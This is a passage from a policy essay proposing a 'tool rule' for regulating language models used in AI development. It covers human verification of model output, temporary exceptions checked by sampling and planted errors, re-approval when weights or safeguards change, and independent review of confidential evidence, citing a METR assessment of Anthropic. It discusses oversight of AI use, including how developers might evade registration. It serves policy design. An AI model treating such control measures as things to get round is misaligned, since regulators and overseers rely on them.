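Language models can't reach the stricter qualification levels, so at first the rule would mostly make developers go back to verifying the models' output. It would also give them a reason to call a quick approval a full check and leave that use of the model off the register. Inspectors could look for this with the audits of staff understanding that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

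A regulator might allow temporary exceptions where a company can't quickly hand the work back to people. The company would have to verify a random sample of finished work and plant known errors to measure how many its checkers find. Each exception should have an expiry date, or it would become the normal way to comply.

The model would need new approval whenever its weights, instructions or surrounding safeguards changed. Companies release new versions every few months, so a regulator could not repeat a full examination each time. It could have the developer rerun a fixed set of private tests and sample some new work, then ask for more if the results had changed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft lists "material modification" as a defined term, which a tool rule could adapt to decide which changes require new approval.

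The outside reader would need access to confidential material to examine the register and the evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred.

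A tool rule could allow this kind of secrecy, since aircraft companies don't publish their qualification evidence either, but whoever reads the evidence needs to see all of it. A government reader would be in a stronger position than one working under an agreement with the developer. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to require independent audits and to have evaluators examine models before both internal and external deployment.

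Whoever reviews the evidence would also need the power to refuse credit for a particular use of the model. After a refusal, the developer could keep its model and continue the project, but people would have to verify the work the model did in that use until the evidence improved.
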